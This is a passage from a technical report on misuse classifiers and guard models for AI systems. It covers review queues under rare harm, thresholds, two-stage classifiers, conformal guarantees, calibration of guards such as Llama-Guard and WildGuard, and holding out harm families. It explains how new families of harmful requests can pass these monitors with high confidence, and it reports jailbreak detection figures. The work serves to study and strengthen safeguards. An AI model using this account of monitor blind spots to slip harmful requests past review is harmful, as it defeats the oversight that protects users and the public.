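The classes also differ in breadth. Each of the 150 intents is narrow, so an unfamiliar query may fit none of them well, and the classifier may spread probability over several. A misuse classifier's "harmless" class includes recipes, homework, computer code and almost everything else people ask about. A new kind of harmful request that lacks the signs of known harm can easily fit into that class, and the classifier is then likely to label it harmless with high confidence.

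## What rarity does to thresholds and review queues

A detector can recognise some requests from a new harm family and still produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose an AI system receives 10 million requests a day, ten of them from a new family, and a detector flags 45% of that family and 1% of all other requests. The 45% is close to the published average for MOOD's guard with both novelty detectors. Each day the detector flags an average of 4.5 requests from the family and about 100,000 others, so only about one flagged request in 22,000 belongs to the new family.

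### How long a review team has to wait

Suppose a team can read 1,000 requests a day. How soon it meets the new family depends on how it picks them.

| What the team reads | Family members read per day | Average wait for one |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests from all traffic | 0.001 | 1,000 days |
| Random flags | 0.045 | 22 days |
| The highest-scoring flags, in an idealised model | 0.65 | 1.5 days |

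The last row assumes that scores follow normal distributions with the same spread for the family and for ordinary requests. Real queues are probably much worse. If 0.1% of traffic belongs to known kinds of harm, those 10,000 requests a day alone could fill the top of the queue. Harmless but unusual requests would also take up places there, as the Swahili conversations did in MOOD.

Random audits are slow, but they don't depend on the detector. Reading flagged requests finds the family 45 times faster here, which is the detector's recall on the family divided by the share of all traffic it flags. If the detector caught only 1% of the family, the two methods would be equally slow. If it caught none, only the audit could find the family, with about a 31% chance of success in a year. Finding nothing in a year is also weak evidence that no such family exists, because a year of audits would miss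 a family of 82 requests a day 5% of the time.

For one flag in 100 to be real, the false-positive rate must fall from 1% to about 0.0045% while recall stays at 45%. Raising the threshold won't achieve this, because it also lowers recall. In the idealised model, recall has dropped to about 0.2% by the time one flag in 100 is real. The detector would then flag about two requests a day and catch a member of the family about once every seven weeks.

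Under Chow's rule, the chance that a flag belongs to this family is too small to justify a review. With the earlier costs, a request needs a 0.2% probability of harm to justify a review, and the average flag has a 0.0045% probability of belonging to the family. Reading 22,000 flags costs about 4,400, while a missed harm costs 100, so the search is worthwhile only if finding the family lets developers stop more than 44 later requests. That many arrive from this family in less than five days, so a search can be worthwhile even though no single review is. But the operator doesn't know in advance that a family exists. If only one search in ten has something to find, each discovery has to prevent 440 misses.

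### Why AUROC and balanced tests hide the problem

AUROC averages a detector's recall over every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%. Rates below 0.0045% contribute at most 0.000045 to AUROC, because they make up only that fraction of the range. Two detectors can therefore have almost the same AUROC even if, at those rates, one catches nearly the whole family and the other catches none of it.

In the idealised model, the detector in the example has an AUROC of 0.94. A detector with the same 45% recall but a false-positive rate of 0.0045% would have an AUROC of 0.996. It would raise more than 99% fewer false alarms, although its AUROC would be only about 0.06 higher.

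Precision also looks high on benchmarks with a large share of harmful requests, such as *BELLS-O*. If half the requests were harmful, the detector in the example would have a precision of 98%. To show with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 0.0045%, a tester would need to run about 67,000 harmless requests with no false alarms.

Kramár and colleagues allowed for the rarity of attacks when they set thresholds, weighting false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as misses. Under Hu's cost formula, that ratio is right if 0.1% of requests are harmful and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. For a family of harmful requests that makes up one request in a million, the same ratio would be right only if a miss were as bad as 100,000 false alarms.

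Among the 16 probes and language models they compared, the lowest false-positive rate on short, ordinary coding requests was 0.1%, which is 22 times the required 0.0045%. The probe that achieved it wrongly flagged 5.4% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks and missed 28% of attacks that another model had hidden in a story.

### What average selective risk leaves out

Selective risk combines the error rates of all classes. If class k makes up a share πₖ of traffic, and the classifier decides a share cₖ of it with error rate rₖ, then

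selective risk = Σ πₖcₖrₖ / Σ πₖcₖ.

When πₖ is one in a million, passing the whole new family raises selective risk by only about 0.0001 percentage points. An operator would need about 10 billion labelled verdicts to measure a 1% selective risk with a standard error that small. Sending the whole family to review would lower coverage by only a millionth, but it would barely improve the averages used to tune the system.

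A similar problem arises when a system learns which of several models or people should judge a case. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, study routers trained to minimise the average of the chosen judge's error plus the cost of using that judge. Such routers tend to favour the judge who is best for most cases and underuse specialists who are needed for only a few. The paper's remedy is to set a separate confidence margin for each judge. This corrects an imbalance between judges, not between kinds of harm, and the router still needs labelled cases to learn when a specialist does better.

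A risk-coverage curve for a single class, with cₖ on one axis and rₖ on the other, is a simple way to expose a failure on that class. If the classifier always passes a family, its error rate on that family would be 100% at every level of coverage. An operator needs labelled members of the family to draw the curve, so this works only for known harms.

### When abstention widens the gap between groups

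Such curves show that abstention can raise average accuracy and still leave some groups worse off. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text, each with a misleading clue that usually goes with a particular label. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a classifier may learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients who have not been treated yet.

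Average accuracy rose on all five collections as the classifiers abstained more. The group with the lowest accuracy gained less or even lost:

- On pairs of sentences, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. The gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.
- On photographs labelled by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell. The more confident the classifier was about members of this group, the more often it was wrong.
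- On online comments labelled for toxicity, the worst group's accuracy rose a little at some levels of coverage and fell at others.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the classifier's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins near zero. If a group's margins follow a common symmetric distribution, such as the normal, the group's accuracy rises with abstention when it starts above 50% and falls when it starts below. A group that starts below 50% typically has confident errors, so abstention removes a larger share of its correct verdicts than of its errors.

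The figures below are for invented groups whose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier abstains when the margin is between −1 and 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy on decided cases | Share sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 48% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 62% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.003% | 2% |

The middle group would worry anyone who relies on the automatic verdicts, but it is easy to discover because reviewers see most of its members. The last group is the most likely to go undiscovered, because the classifier is confidently wrong about nearly all of it.

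Abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups even when every group starts above 50% accuracy. Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with an imaginary one that made the same numbers of correct and wrong decisions but spread them across groups at random. The real classifiers did worse on the worst group. A real classifier can do at least as well as the imaginary one only if enough of the worst group's cases lie near the decision boundary, where abstention begins. For instance, if the worst group has a 35% error rate and the others have 5%, the share of its cases right at the boundary must be at least seven times theirs.

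Training can correct much of this. When Jones and colleagues trained classifiers to minimise the loss of the group with the highest loss, the groups became similarly accurate, and abstention then helped all of them. But this method needs a group label on every training example, and people can't label a family of requests they haven't noticed.

### A separate threshold for each class

Chow's rule uses one threshold for every class, which works when the posteriors are correct. If a classifier overestimates one class and underestimates another, it should be harder to satisfy about the first. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, therefore give each class its own threshold. If class i has the highest estimated posterior, the classifier abstains when

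P(i | x) < Tᵢ.

A search on labelled data chooses the thresholds to maximise accuracy on decided cases without exceeding a limit on abstentions. It starts with no abstentions and, at each step, raises whichever threshold gains the most accuracy per extra abstention.

Fumera and colleagues tested this on 10,944 pixels from images of English farmland, which showed sugar beet, potatoes and three other classes. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule when the classifiers abstained on up to 20% of pixels. However, the researchers fitted the thresholds on the same pixels they used for the comparison. Equal thresholds reproduce Chow's rule, so the best separate ones can never do worse on the data used to fit them. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how well separate thresholds would work on new pixels.

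The review band for misuse described earlier has separate thresholds, 0.998 for "harmless" and 0.8 for "harmful". The "harmless" threshold would have to rise above 0.9995 to catch a new family of harmful requests that scores 0.0005. Fitting the thresholds to labelled data with no examples of that family would give no reason to raise it that far, because nearly all verdicts with that confidence would be correct.

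Other methods set the thresholds differently but also rely on labels. Guan and colleagues limit the abstention rate separately for each class, for example to 30% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. This is useful when nobody can quantify how bad each kind of error is, but the operator needs labelled harmful requests to measure the abstention rate for that class. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) chooses the thresholds at which decisions give the most information about the true labels.

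A classifier can also learn its review band during training. Sousa and Cardoso (2018), in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, copy every training example, then weight errors on one class more heavily in the first copy and errors on the other class more heavily in the second. This produces two boundaries that don't cross, and the classifier abstains between them. Weighting missed harms heavily enough moves one boundary far into the "harmless" region, but only misses among the training examples affect its position.

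### Rejection for balanced or worst-group error

Another remedy changes the average itself, so that a small group counts as much as a large one. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, divide the labels into K groups and minimise

(1/K) Σ Pr(wrong | decided, group k) + c × Pr(abstain).

The classifier picks the label with the largest value of P(y | x) / α(y), and abstains when that value is below

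Σ [1/α(y′) − μ(y′)] P(y′ | x) − c,

where the sum runs over all labels y′. Here α(y) is K times the share of all cases that belong to y's group and receive a verdict, and μ(y) adjusts how many cases the rule accepts from the group. Suppose there are two groups, a rare one makes up 3% of cases, and the classifier decides everything. Then α is 0.06 for the rare group and 1.94 for the common one. With one label in each group, a 5% probability of the rare label outweighs a 95% probability of the common one, because 0.05/0.06 is greater than 0.95/1.94.

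The weights are hard to find because they depend on which cases the rule abstains on. Narasimhan and colleagues start with guessed weights, apply the rule to labelled data, count how many cases it decides in each group, and repeat. For the worst-group version, they also raise the weight of the group with the higher error rate.

They tested this on photographs from many common classes and a "tail" of classes with at most 20 training examples each. The table gives the area under the curve of worst-group error against abstention, where lower is better. The last column is for Chow's rule on a classifier retrained to focus on the worst group, as Jones and colleagues recommend.

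| Photographs | Share in the tail | Chow's rule | New rule | Chow's rule after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3% | 0.883 | 0.321 | 0.333 |
| ImageNet | 2% | 0.685 | 0.213 | 0.211 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 12% | 0.162 | 0.113 | 0.117 |

The new rule does about as well as retraining and is much easier to add to an existing classifier. Chow's rule still had the lowest ordinary error rate, as the theory predicts.

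A tail of 2% to 12% is far more common than one request in a million. At one in a million, balanced error has a serious drawback because it gives false alarms on 1% of ordinary traffic the same weight as missing 1% of the family. In the idealised model, the threshold with the lowest balanced error would catch 8.6 of the ten members but raise about 1.4 million false alarms a day. Preventing this would require a limit on the workload.

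The rule also requires known groups. An unnamed family has no term in the sum, and nobody can estimate its α without labelled members. Using "harmful" and "harmless" as the only groups doesn't solve this, because known harms dominate the harmful group's error rate. The best rule then reduces to a fixed threshold for each class, so it can surface only what a lower threshold would.

### Two-stage classifiers

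A cheaper way to shorten the queue is to have a second, costlier model check the flags before people read them. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the combined rates for two stages whose errors are independent once the true label is known:

- combined recall = first recall × second recall
- combined false-positive rate = first rate × second rate

Suppose the second stage in the example flags 90% of the family members it receives and 1% of the harmless requests. The two stages together then have a recall of 40.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The team receives about 1,000 flags a day, can read them all, and sees about four members of the family a day instead of one every 22 days. For one flag in 100 to be real, the second stage's false-positive rate would have to be 0.4%.

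How much the second stage helps depends on how often it flags a kind of harm it wasn't trained on. If it flags only 1% of the requests from the new family that reach it, the average wait is 22 days again, and the extra computation has brought no benefit. If it clears all of them, reviewers will never see one, and the team would do better to read the first stage's flags at random.

The errors are often not independent. *Agentic Security* warns that two models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, even with different prompts. If the second stage repeats a tenth of the first stage's false alarms and judges the rest independently, it passes on 10.9% of all the first stage's false alarms instead of 1%, and the queue grows from 1,000 false flags a day to 10,900. If it repeats every false alarm, it removes none. The paper therefore recommends a second stage that differs in some important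 way, such as its developer or the kind of evidence it examines.

Cunningham and colleagues found support for this at Anthropic. On attempted jailbreaks, the scores of a probe and a language-model classifier were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier blocked more attacks. But the probe and the classifiers were trained on the same kind of data, so they could still all miss a harm absent from that data.

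The formulas also assume that a request counts as harmful only if both stages flag it. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calls this "confirmation" and contrasts it with "screening", in which the second stage reads the requests the first stage passed and either stage can flag a request. The two designs give very different results at the rates above.

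| Design | Requests sent to the second stage each day | Family members flagged | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 100,000 | 4.05 | 1,000 |
| Screening | 9.9 million | 9.45 | 199,000 |

Screening can recover members the first stage missed, but it costs almost as much as running the larger model on everything. In three of the paper's tests, the best screening system sent 58% to 91% of requests to the second stage and cut costs by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.7. The paper also warns against combining the low cost of confirmation with the high recall of screening, as an earlier implementation did, because no single system has both.

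### Figures from Anthropic and Google

Cunningham and colleagues report how four versions of Anthropic's system performed. An "exchange" is a request together with the reply.

| System | Share sent to second stage | Share of traffic refused | Compute, relative to the first system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | None | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for exchanges | None | 0.038% | 150% |
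| Small classifier, then a larger one | About 10% | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 5.5% | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The second stage mainly reduced compute. The third system refused almost the same share of traffic as the second, while compute fell by a factor of 5.4. Only part of that drop came from the two-stage design, because updating the larger classifier had already cut compute by a factor of three. The final version averages the scores of the probe and the classifier for the exchanges it sends on, so the second stage does not strictly confirm the first. Anthropic measured the system's rates on real traffic in December 2025, without letting it block anything.

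At 10 million requests a day, the final system would send 550,000 exchanges to its second stage and refuse 5,000. Some of those refusals would be correct, so its false-positive rate is at most 0.05%, which could be 11 times the rate the example requires. If the system caught 45% of a new family of harmful requests, a team that read 1,000 randomly chosen refusals a day would find about one request from that family. The 45% is hypothetical, because Anthropic's testers tried only to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

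In tests at Google, Kramár and colleagues found that sending more cases to the second stage, a language model, reduced the error rate only up to a point, after which it rose again. They chose the cut-offs using labelled cyber attacks. Anthropic set the first-stage threshold of its third system to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests. Both choices determine how many known attacks reach the second stage, but a new family of attacks may score well below either cut-off.

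## What can be promised with few labelled examples

Google and Anthropic could choose those cut-offs because they had a set of labelled attacks for testing. An operator has few or no labelled examples of a new family of harmful requests, and each part of an abstaining classifier needs labels for a different purpose.

| Part | Labels it needs |
|---|---|
| Score | Harmful and harmless training examples, unless a general model scores requests against a written policy |
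| Calibration | Labelled cases at every score level that the operator relies on |
| Threshold | Harmless cases to limit false alarms, and harmful cases to promise a level of recall |
| Proof that it works | Fresh harmful cases from the traffic that the promise covers |

Limiting false alarms is much easier than establishing recall, which requires labelled harmful requests. *ConformalGuard* (2026) sets its thresholds on harmless cases alone and recommends at least 1,000 of them, with full human review at the start. Even unlabelled traffic is nearly good enough for limiting false alarms. If 0.1% of requests are harmful and a threshold flags 1% of all traffic, it flags at most about 1.001% of harmless requests.

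### How many test cases a promise needs

The binomial bound on selective risk described earlier also works for miss rates. If a classifier flags or reviews all n harmful requests in a test, the 95% upper bound u on its miss rate comes from

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u ≈ 3/n.

With no misses, a bound of 1% requires 299 cases and a bound of 0.1% requires 2,995. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates the second figure for false alarms by a detector of AI-written text. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a tester who sees one needs 473 cases for a bound of 1%.

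Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as an age group. For a subgroup, n counts only the patients in it. Likewise, for a harm family, n counts only the test cases from that family.

| Cases from the family, none missed | 95% upper bound on the family's miss rate |
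|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Thousands of tests on other families don't change the first row. If the family makes up one request in a million, a random sample would need about 299 million requests to include 299 from that family.

The bound also assumes that the test cases are independent and representative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives three conditions for safety tests of AI models: there must be enough cases, they must resemble real use, and success on them must carry over to other prompts. A larger benchmark guarantees only the first condition.

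Kaur also compares the evidence from a clean test with that from a single failure. Suppose a model fails on either one prompt in 100,000 or one in 200,000. A clean run of 520 prompts is almost equally likely in both cases, so it barely supports the lower rate. One failure in the 520 is about twice as likely at the higher rate, so when failures are this rare, a single failure is much stronger evidence than a clean run.

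### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction can set a threshold with fewer cases, but its guarantee is weaker. It assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, as with independent draws from one unchanging source.

Take n harmful calibration requests that the classifier did not train on, and one new harmful request. If all n + 1 are exchangeable, the argument has three steps:

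1. Each request is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance that the new one scores below all the others is at most 1/(n + 1).
2. The operator sets the review threshold at the lowest calibration score. The classifier then misses the new request only if it scores below all n calibration requests.
3. The chance of a miss is therefore at most 1/(n + 1). This is 5% for 19 calibration cases and 1% for 99.

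More cases allow a higher threshold. If the threshold is the kth-lowest calibration score, the chance of a miss is at most k/(n + 1), so an operator with 99 cases can promise 95% recall by using the fifth-lowest score. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) sets out the facts about ranks behind this bound. With fewer than 19 cases, no threshold based on the scores can promise 95%. In that situation, *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) and *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) use an infinite threshold, so the method never rules the class out. A misuse classifier that did the same would send every request to review.

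The calibration cases must all be harmful. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) reports that one threshold for all classes can fail the rarer class, and that a separate threshold for each class corrects this.

The promise is also an average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky sample can lead to poor results. With 19 cases and the lowest score as the threshold, true recall is below 95% for about 38% of samples (0.95¹⁹) and below 90% for about 14%. An operator who wants to be confident about the one sample they have can calculate the number of cases needed with a binomial formula from *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012). This number is the same as for a test with no misses.

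| Recall | Cases to promise it on average | Cases to promise it with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 |

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) also recommends a guarantee for the individual sample when calibration data are scarce.

Neither kind of promise limits the number of reviews. If one of the 19 calibration requests scores 0.0005, the threshold drops to that score, and reviewers may receive most of the traffic. *Conf-Guard* (2026), which applies conformal methods to jailbreak detection with abstention, points out that a method that never rules out any label meets the guarantee but is useless.

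### Why the promise lapses for a new family

The first step of the ranking argument fails if a new family of harmful requests appears after calibration. Its requests come from a different source than the calibration cases, and they may all score below every one of those cases. If an operator promises 99% recall and a family that the classifier always misses then grows to 10% of harmful requests, average recall falls to about 89%.

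If the family already existed but the calibration sample contained none of it, the average promise still holds. But a classifier can meet a 99% average while missing an entire family that makes up less than 1% of harmful requests.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, study classifiers that name the class, as a guard does when it names the harm family. A list of known families can't include a new one, so the guaranteed coverage drops by the probability that the next case is from a new family. The Good–Turing estimate of that probability is

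number of families seen exactly once / number of cases.

Suppose reviewers sort 500 randomly chosen harmful requests into families, and 15 families appear only once. About 3% of harmful requests then belong to families missing from the sample. This is one of the few things an operator can estimate about unseen families without an example of one. But the 500 requests must not be drawn from those the classifier flags, because a family it always passes would never appear. The estimate also doesn't show which requests are new. Xie and colleagues' method adds a "joker" label, which stands for all unseen classes, when it can't rule out that a case is new. A classifier could treat that label as a reason to abstain.

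In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) try to set a threshold for a class with no calibration cases by learning from the other classes how the right threshold depends on the classifier's internal weights for a class. On 300 ImageNet classes, this raised coverage for the worst-served class by 5.8 percentage points, which was 42% of the gain possible with the test labels. On another collection of photographs, it gained nothing. The classifier had trained on all of these classes. It has no weights specific to a new harm family, so the method can't set a threshold for one.

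### A reject option with an error guarantee

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, use conformal prediction to decide when a two-label classifier should abstain. For each request, the method tests "harmful" and "harmless" separately and drops a label if the request would be too unusual an example of it. The classifier gives a verdict only if exactly one label remains. It abstains if both remain (ambiguity rejection) or if neither does (novelty rejection).

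Let ε be the chance that the method drops the true label. It never does so when both labels remain and always does so when none remain. Therefore

ε = P(no label) + P(wrong | one label) × P(one label),

which gives

error rate among verdicts = (ε − P(no label)) / P(one label).

If ε is 2%, no label remains for 0.5% of requests and one label remains for 90%, then about 1.7% of verdicts are wrong.

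This figure covers only the requests that get a verdict and averages over harmful and harmless ones, so it can hide failures on rare harms, as selective risk can. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues explain that nobody can calculate a separate figure for each true label, because that requires knowing how many of the cases with no remaining label truly have each label.

The formula is exact for a system that learns the true label after every case. For a classifier that an operator calibrates once on h cases, they replace ε with the stricter value

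ε − √(ln(1/δ) / (2h)),

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If ε is 5% and δ is 0.05, this is negative until h reaches 600. Vovk calls this kind of formula "somewhat crude", and the exact binomial version needs only 59 cases.

As with Transcendent, whether the method rejects a new family depends on how it measures what is unusual. In one experiment, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues used the distance to the nearest example with the same label. With that measure, the method could reject a request far from both classes, but it gave a verdict on at most about 40% of the experiment's cases.

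### Calibration of existing guard models

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. They grouped each model's verdicts by confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

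The best average ECE was 14.4% for requests, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for replies, from MD-Judge. Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. They found three main failures:

- **Overconfidence:** most verdicts from Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%, well above their accuracy.
- **Jailbreaks:** WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on disguised requests, but an ECE of 34.9%.
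- **Changes in the source:** Llama-Guard's ECE on replies to jailbreaks ranged from 10.5% to 49.4%, depending on which model had written them.

They then tried three corrections. Temperature scaling needs labelled examples, so they fitted it on XSTest and applied it to the other benchmarks. Contextual calibration estimates a guard's bias from its verdict on a blank input. Batch calibration uses the average score across a batch of unlabelled cases. The table gives average ECE.

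| Guard and task | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard, requests | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-Guard3, requests | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| WildGuard, requests | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |
| MD-Judge, replies | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% | 14.6% |

The two corrections that need no labels can do more harm than good. Batch calibration would be especially unsuitable for ordinary traffic because it assigns a request with an average score a 50% probability of being harmful, even if only one request in 1,000 is harmful.

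Newer guards are still miscalibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.75% for its own LLaDA-Guard, the lowest in its comparison. It finds that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the most accurate guards, but that their confidence is less reliable.

### The lowest probabilities are the hardest to check

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor measure of whether a misuse classifier's scores are accurate in the range where it decides whether to abstain. With the earlier costs, review becomes worthwhile when the probability of harm reaches 0.2%. If a classifier assigns a probability of 0.05% to requests that are harmful 0.3% of the time, it passes all of them when it should send them to review, yet this error adds at most 0.25 percentage points to ECE.

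Checking such low scores takes far more labels than checking high ones. Among 1,000 requests with a true probability of 0.8, about 800 are harmful, and the estimated rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Among 1,000 with a true probability of 0.002, about two are harmful, and any number from zero to five would be unsurprising. Even with 10,000 labels and 20 harmful requests, the 95% interval for the rate is about 0.12% to 0.31%.

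The lower threshold is r/b, the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed harm. If the cost of a missed harm rises tenfold, the threshold falls to 0.0002, and an operator needs about 100,000 labels for the same relative precision. The asymmetric form of Chow's rule therefore needs the most labels for the worst harms, and it needs them in the part of the score range where harmful examples are scarcest.

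Some guards don't produce usable scores in this range. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard that reasons before it answers and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. With false alarms limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. In *ConformalGuard*, a similar limit cut GPT-4o's recall from 88.7% to 56.4%. Breaking ties at random raised recall to 80%, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on chance.

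### Synthetic examples and assorted outliers

Developers can have a language model write the missing harmful examples, as Anthropic does for Constitutional Classifiers. They can use these examples to train the classifier, set a threshold and estimate recall on similar requests. The estimate applies to a real family of requests only if the classifier scores them much like the synthetic ones.

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found a related problem in checking whether sources support the claims that cite them. Whether a guarantee held on new data depended on how difficult the negative calibration examples were. Recalibrating on examples from actual use restored the guarantee but required more review. Likewise, a threshold calibrated on synthetic harmful requests would be too high if those requests were more blatant than real ones.

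Synthetic examples can also make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a model writes 300 variations on ten requests, and the classifier treats all variations of a request alike. The test then has only ten independent cases. If the classifier misses none, the upper bound on its miss rate is 26%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent cases would give.

Outlier exposure doesn't require developers to imagine the new harm. For a misuse classifier, they would use assorted unusual texts as the outliers and minimise

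total loss = loss on labelled examples + λ × loss on outliers,

where λ sets the weight of the outliers and the second loss is lowest when every outlier scores 0.5. Suppose outliers make up a weighted share w of the training examples of some type, and the rest are harmless. With the usual logarithmic loss, the best score for that type is w/2. It rises above the review threshold of 0.002 once w exceeds 0.4%, so a few well-placed outliers could be enough. However, harmless requests of the same type would go to review too.

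The method assumes that the classifier will treat a new family of harmful requests more like the outliers than like ordinary traffic. In Hein and colleagues' experiment, training on noise greatly lowered confidence on house numbers but not on photographs that resembled the training photographs. Developers can hold out some outliers to estimate how often the classifier abstains on similar texts, but this doesn't measure recall on a new kind of harm.

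### What unlabelled traffic can estimate

Unlabelled traffic shows how many requests each threshold would send to review and whether the mix of requests is changing. *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (2025) describes how to apply conformal prediction with only an unlabelled test set.

Unlabelled requests cannot establish recall without an assumption about their labels. Two streams can contain identical requests, with one group of them harmful in the first stream and harmless in the second. Every statistic that ignores labels is the same for both streams, but recall can be very different. If an operator uses the classifier's own verdicts as labels, a new family of harmful requests that the classifier confidently passes counts as harmless, and estimated recall stays high.

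As with POSCOD, spotting a new family of harmful requests requires it to be common enough, and different enough from ordinary requests, to noticeably change the mix of traffic.

### Leaving out one family at a time

Developers can simulate a new harm by hiding a known one from the classifier:

1. Remove every example of one harm family from the training and calibration data, including near-duplicates and synthetic variations.
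2. Retrain the classifier and set its thresholds using the remaining data, with the same review budget as the real system.
3. Run the removed family through the classifier, and record how much of it the classifier flags, abstains on and passes.
4. Put the family back and repeat with the next one.

Holding out whole classes of harmful requests from training directly tests whether the classifier abstains on requests unlike those it trained on. Octadion and colleagues follow three useful rules in their experiments. They fit nothing on the held-out classes, report results for those classes separately, and compare methods only at an equal average number of labels per case, which for a misuse classifier would mean an equal number of reviews. They also found that with fewer than about 35 test examples per class, even a method that used the test labels could not show an improvement for the worst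 class.

The ranking argument also works for whole families. If the next family is exchangeable with F held-out ones, the chance that its recall is lower than all of theirs is at most 1/(F + 1). An operator therefore needs 19 held-out families to promise with 95% probability that recall on the next one will be no lower than the lowest of theirs. Islam and Surdeanu held out four randomly chosen topics, and the lowest recall was about 45%. If the next topic is exchangeable with those four, the chance that its recall is lower is at most one in five. Feng and colleagues left out seven kinds of failure, and their guard caught none of the insecure code, so the lowest recall was zero, which is not a useful lower limit.

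The argument is exact when developers train a single classifier without any of the held-out families. It is approximate when they hold out one family at a time, because the final classifier is trained on one more family than each test version.

Future families are also unlikely to be exchangeable with known ones. Developers can only hold out families that somebody has already noticed, and these are probably easier to detect than those nobody has found. People who misuse AI systems also change their requests when a classifier blocks them. If a guard is built on a language model, its pretraining data may include text about the held-out harm. Poor results on held-out families are therefore a strong warning, while good results are weaker evidence that the classifier will abstain on a new family.
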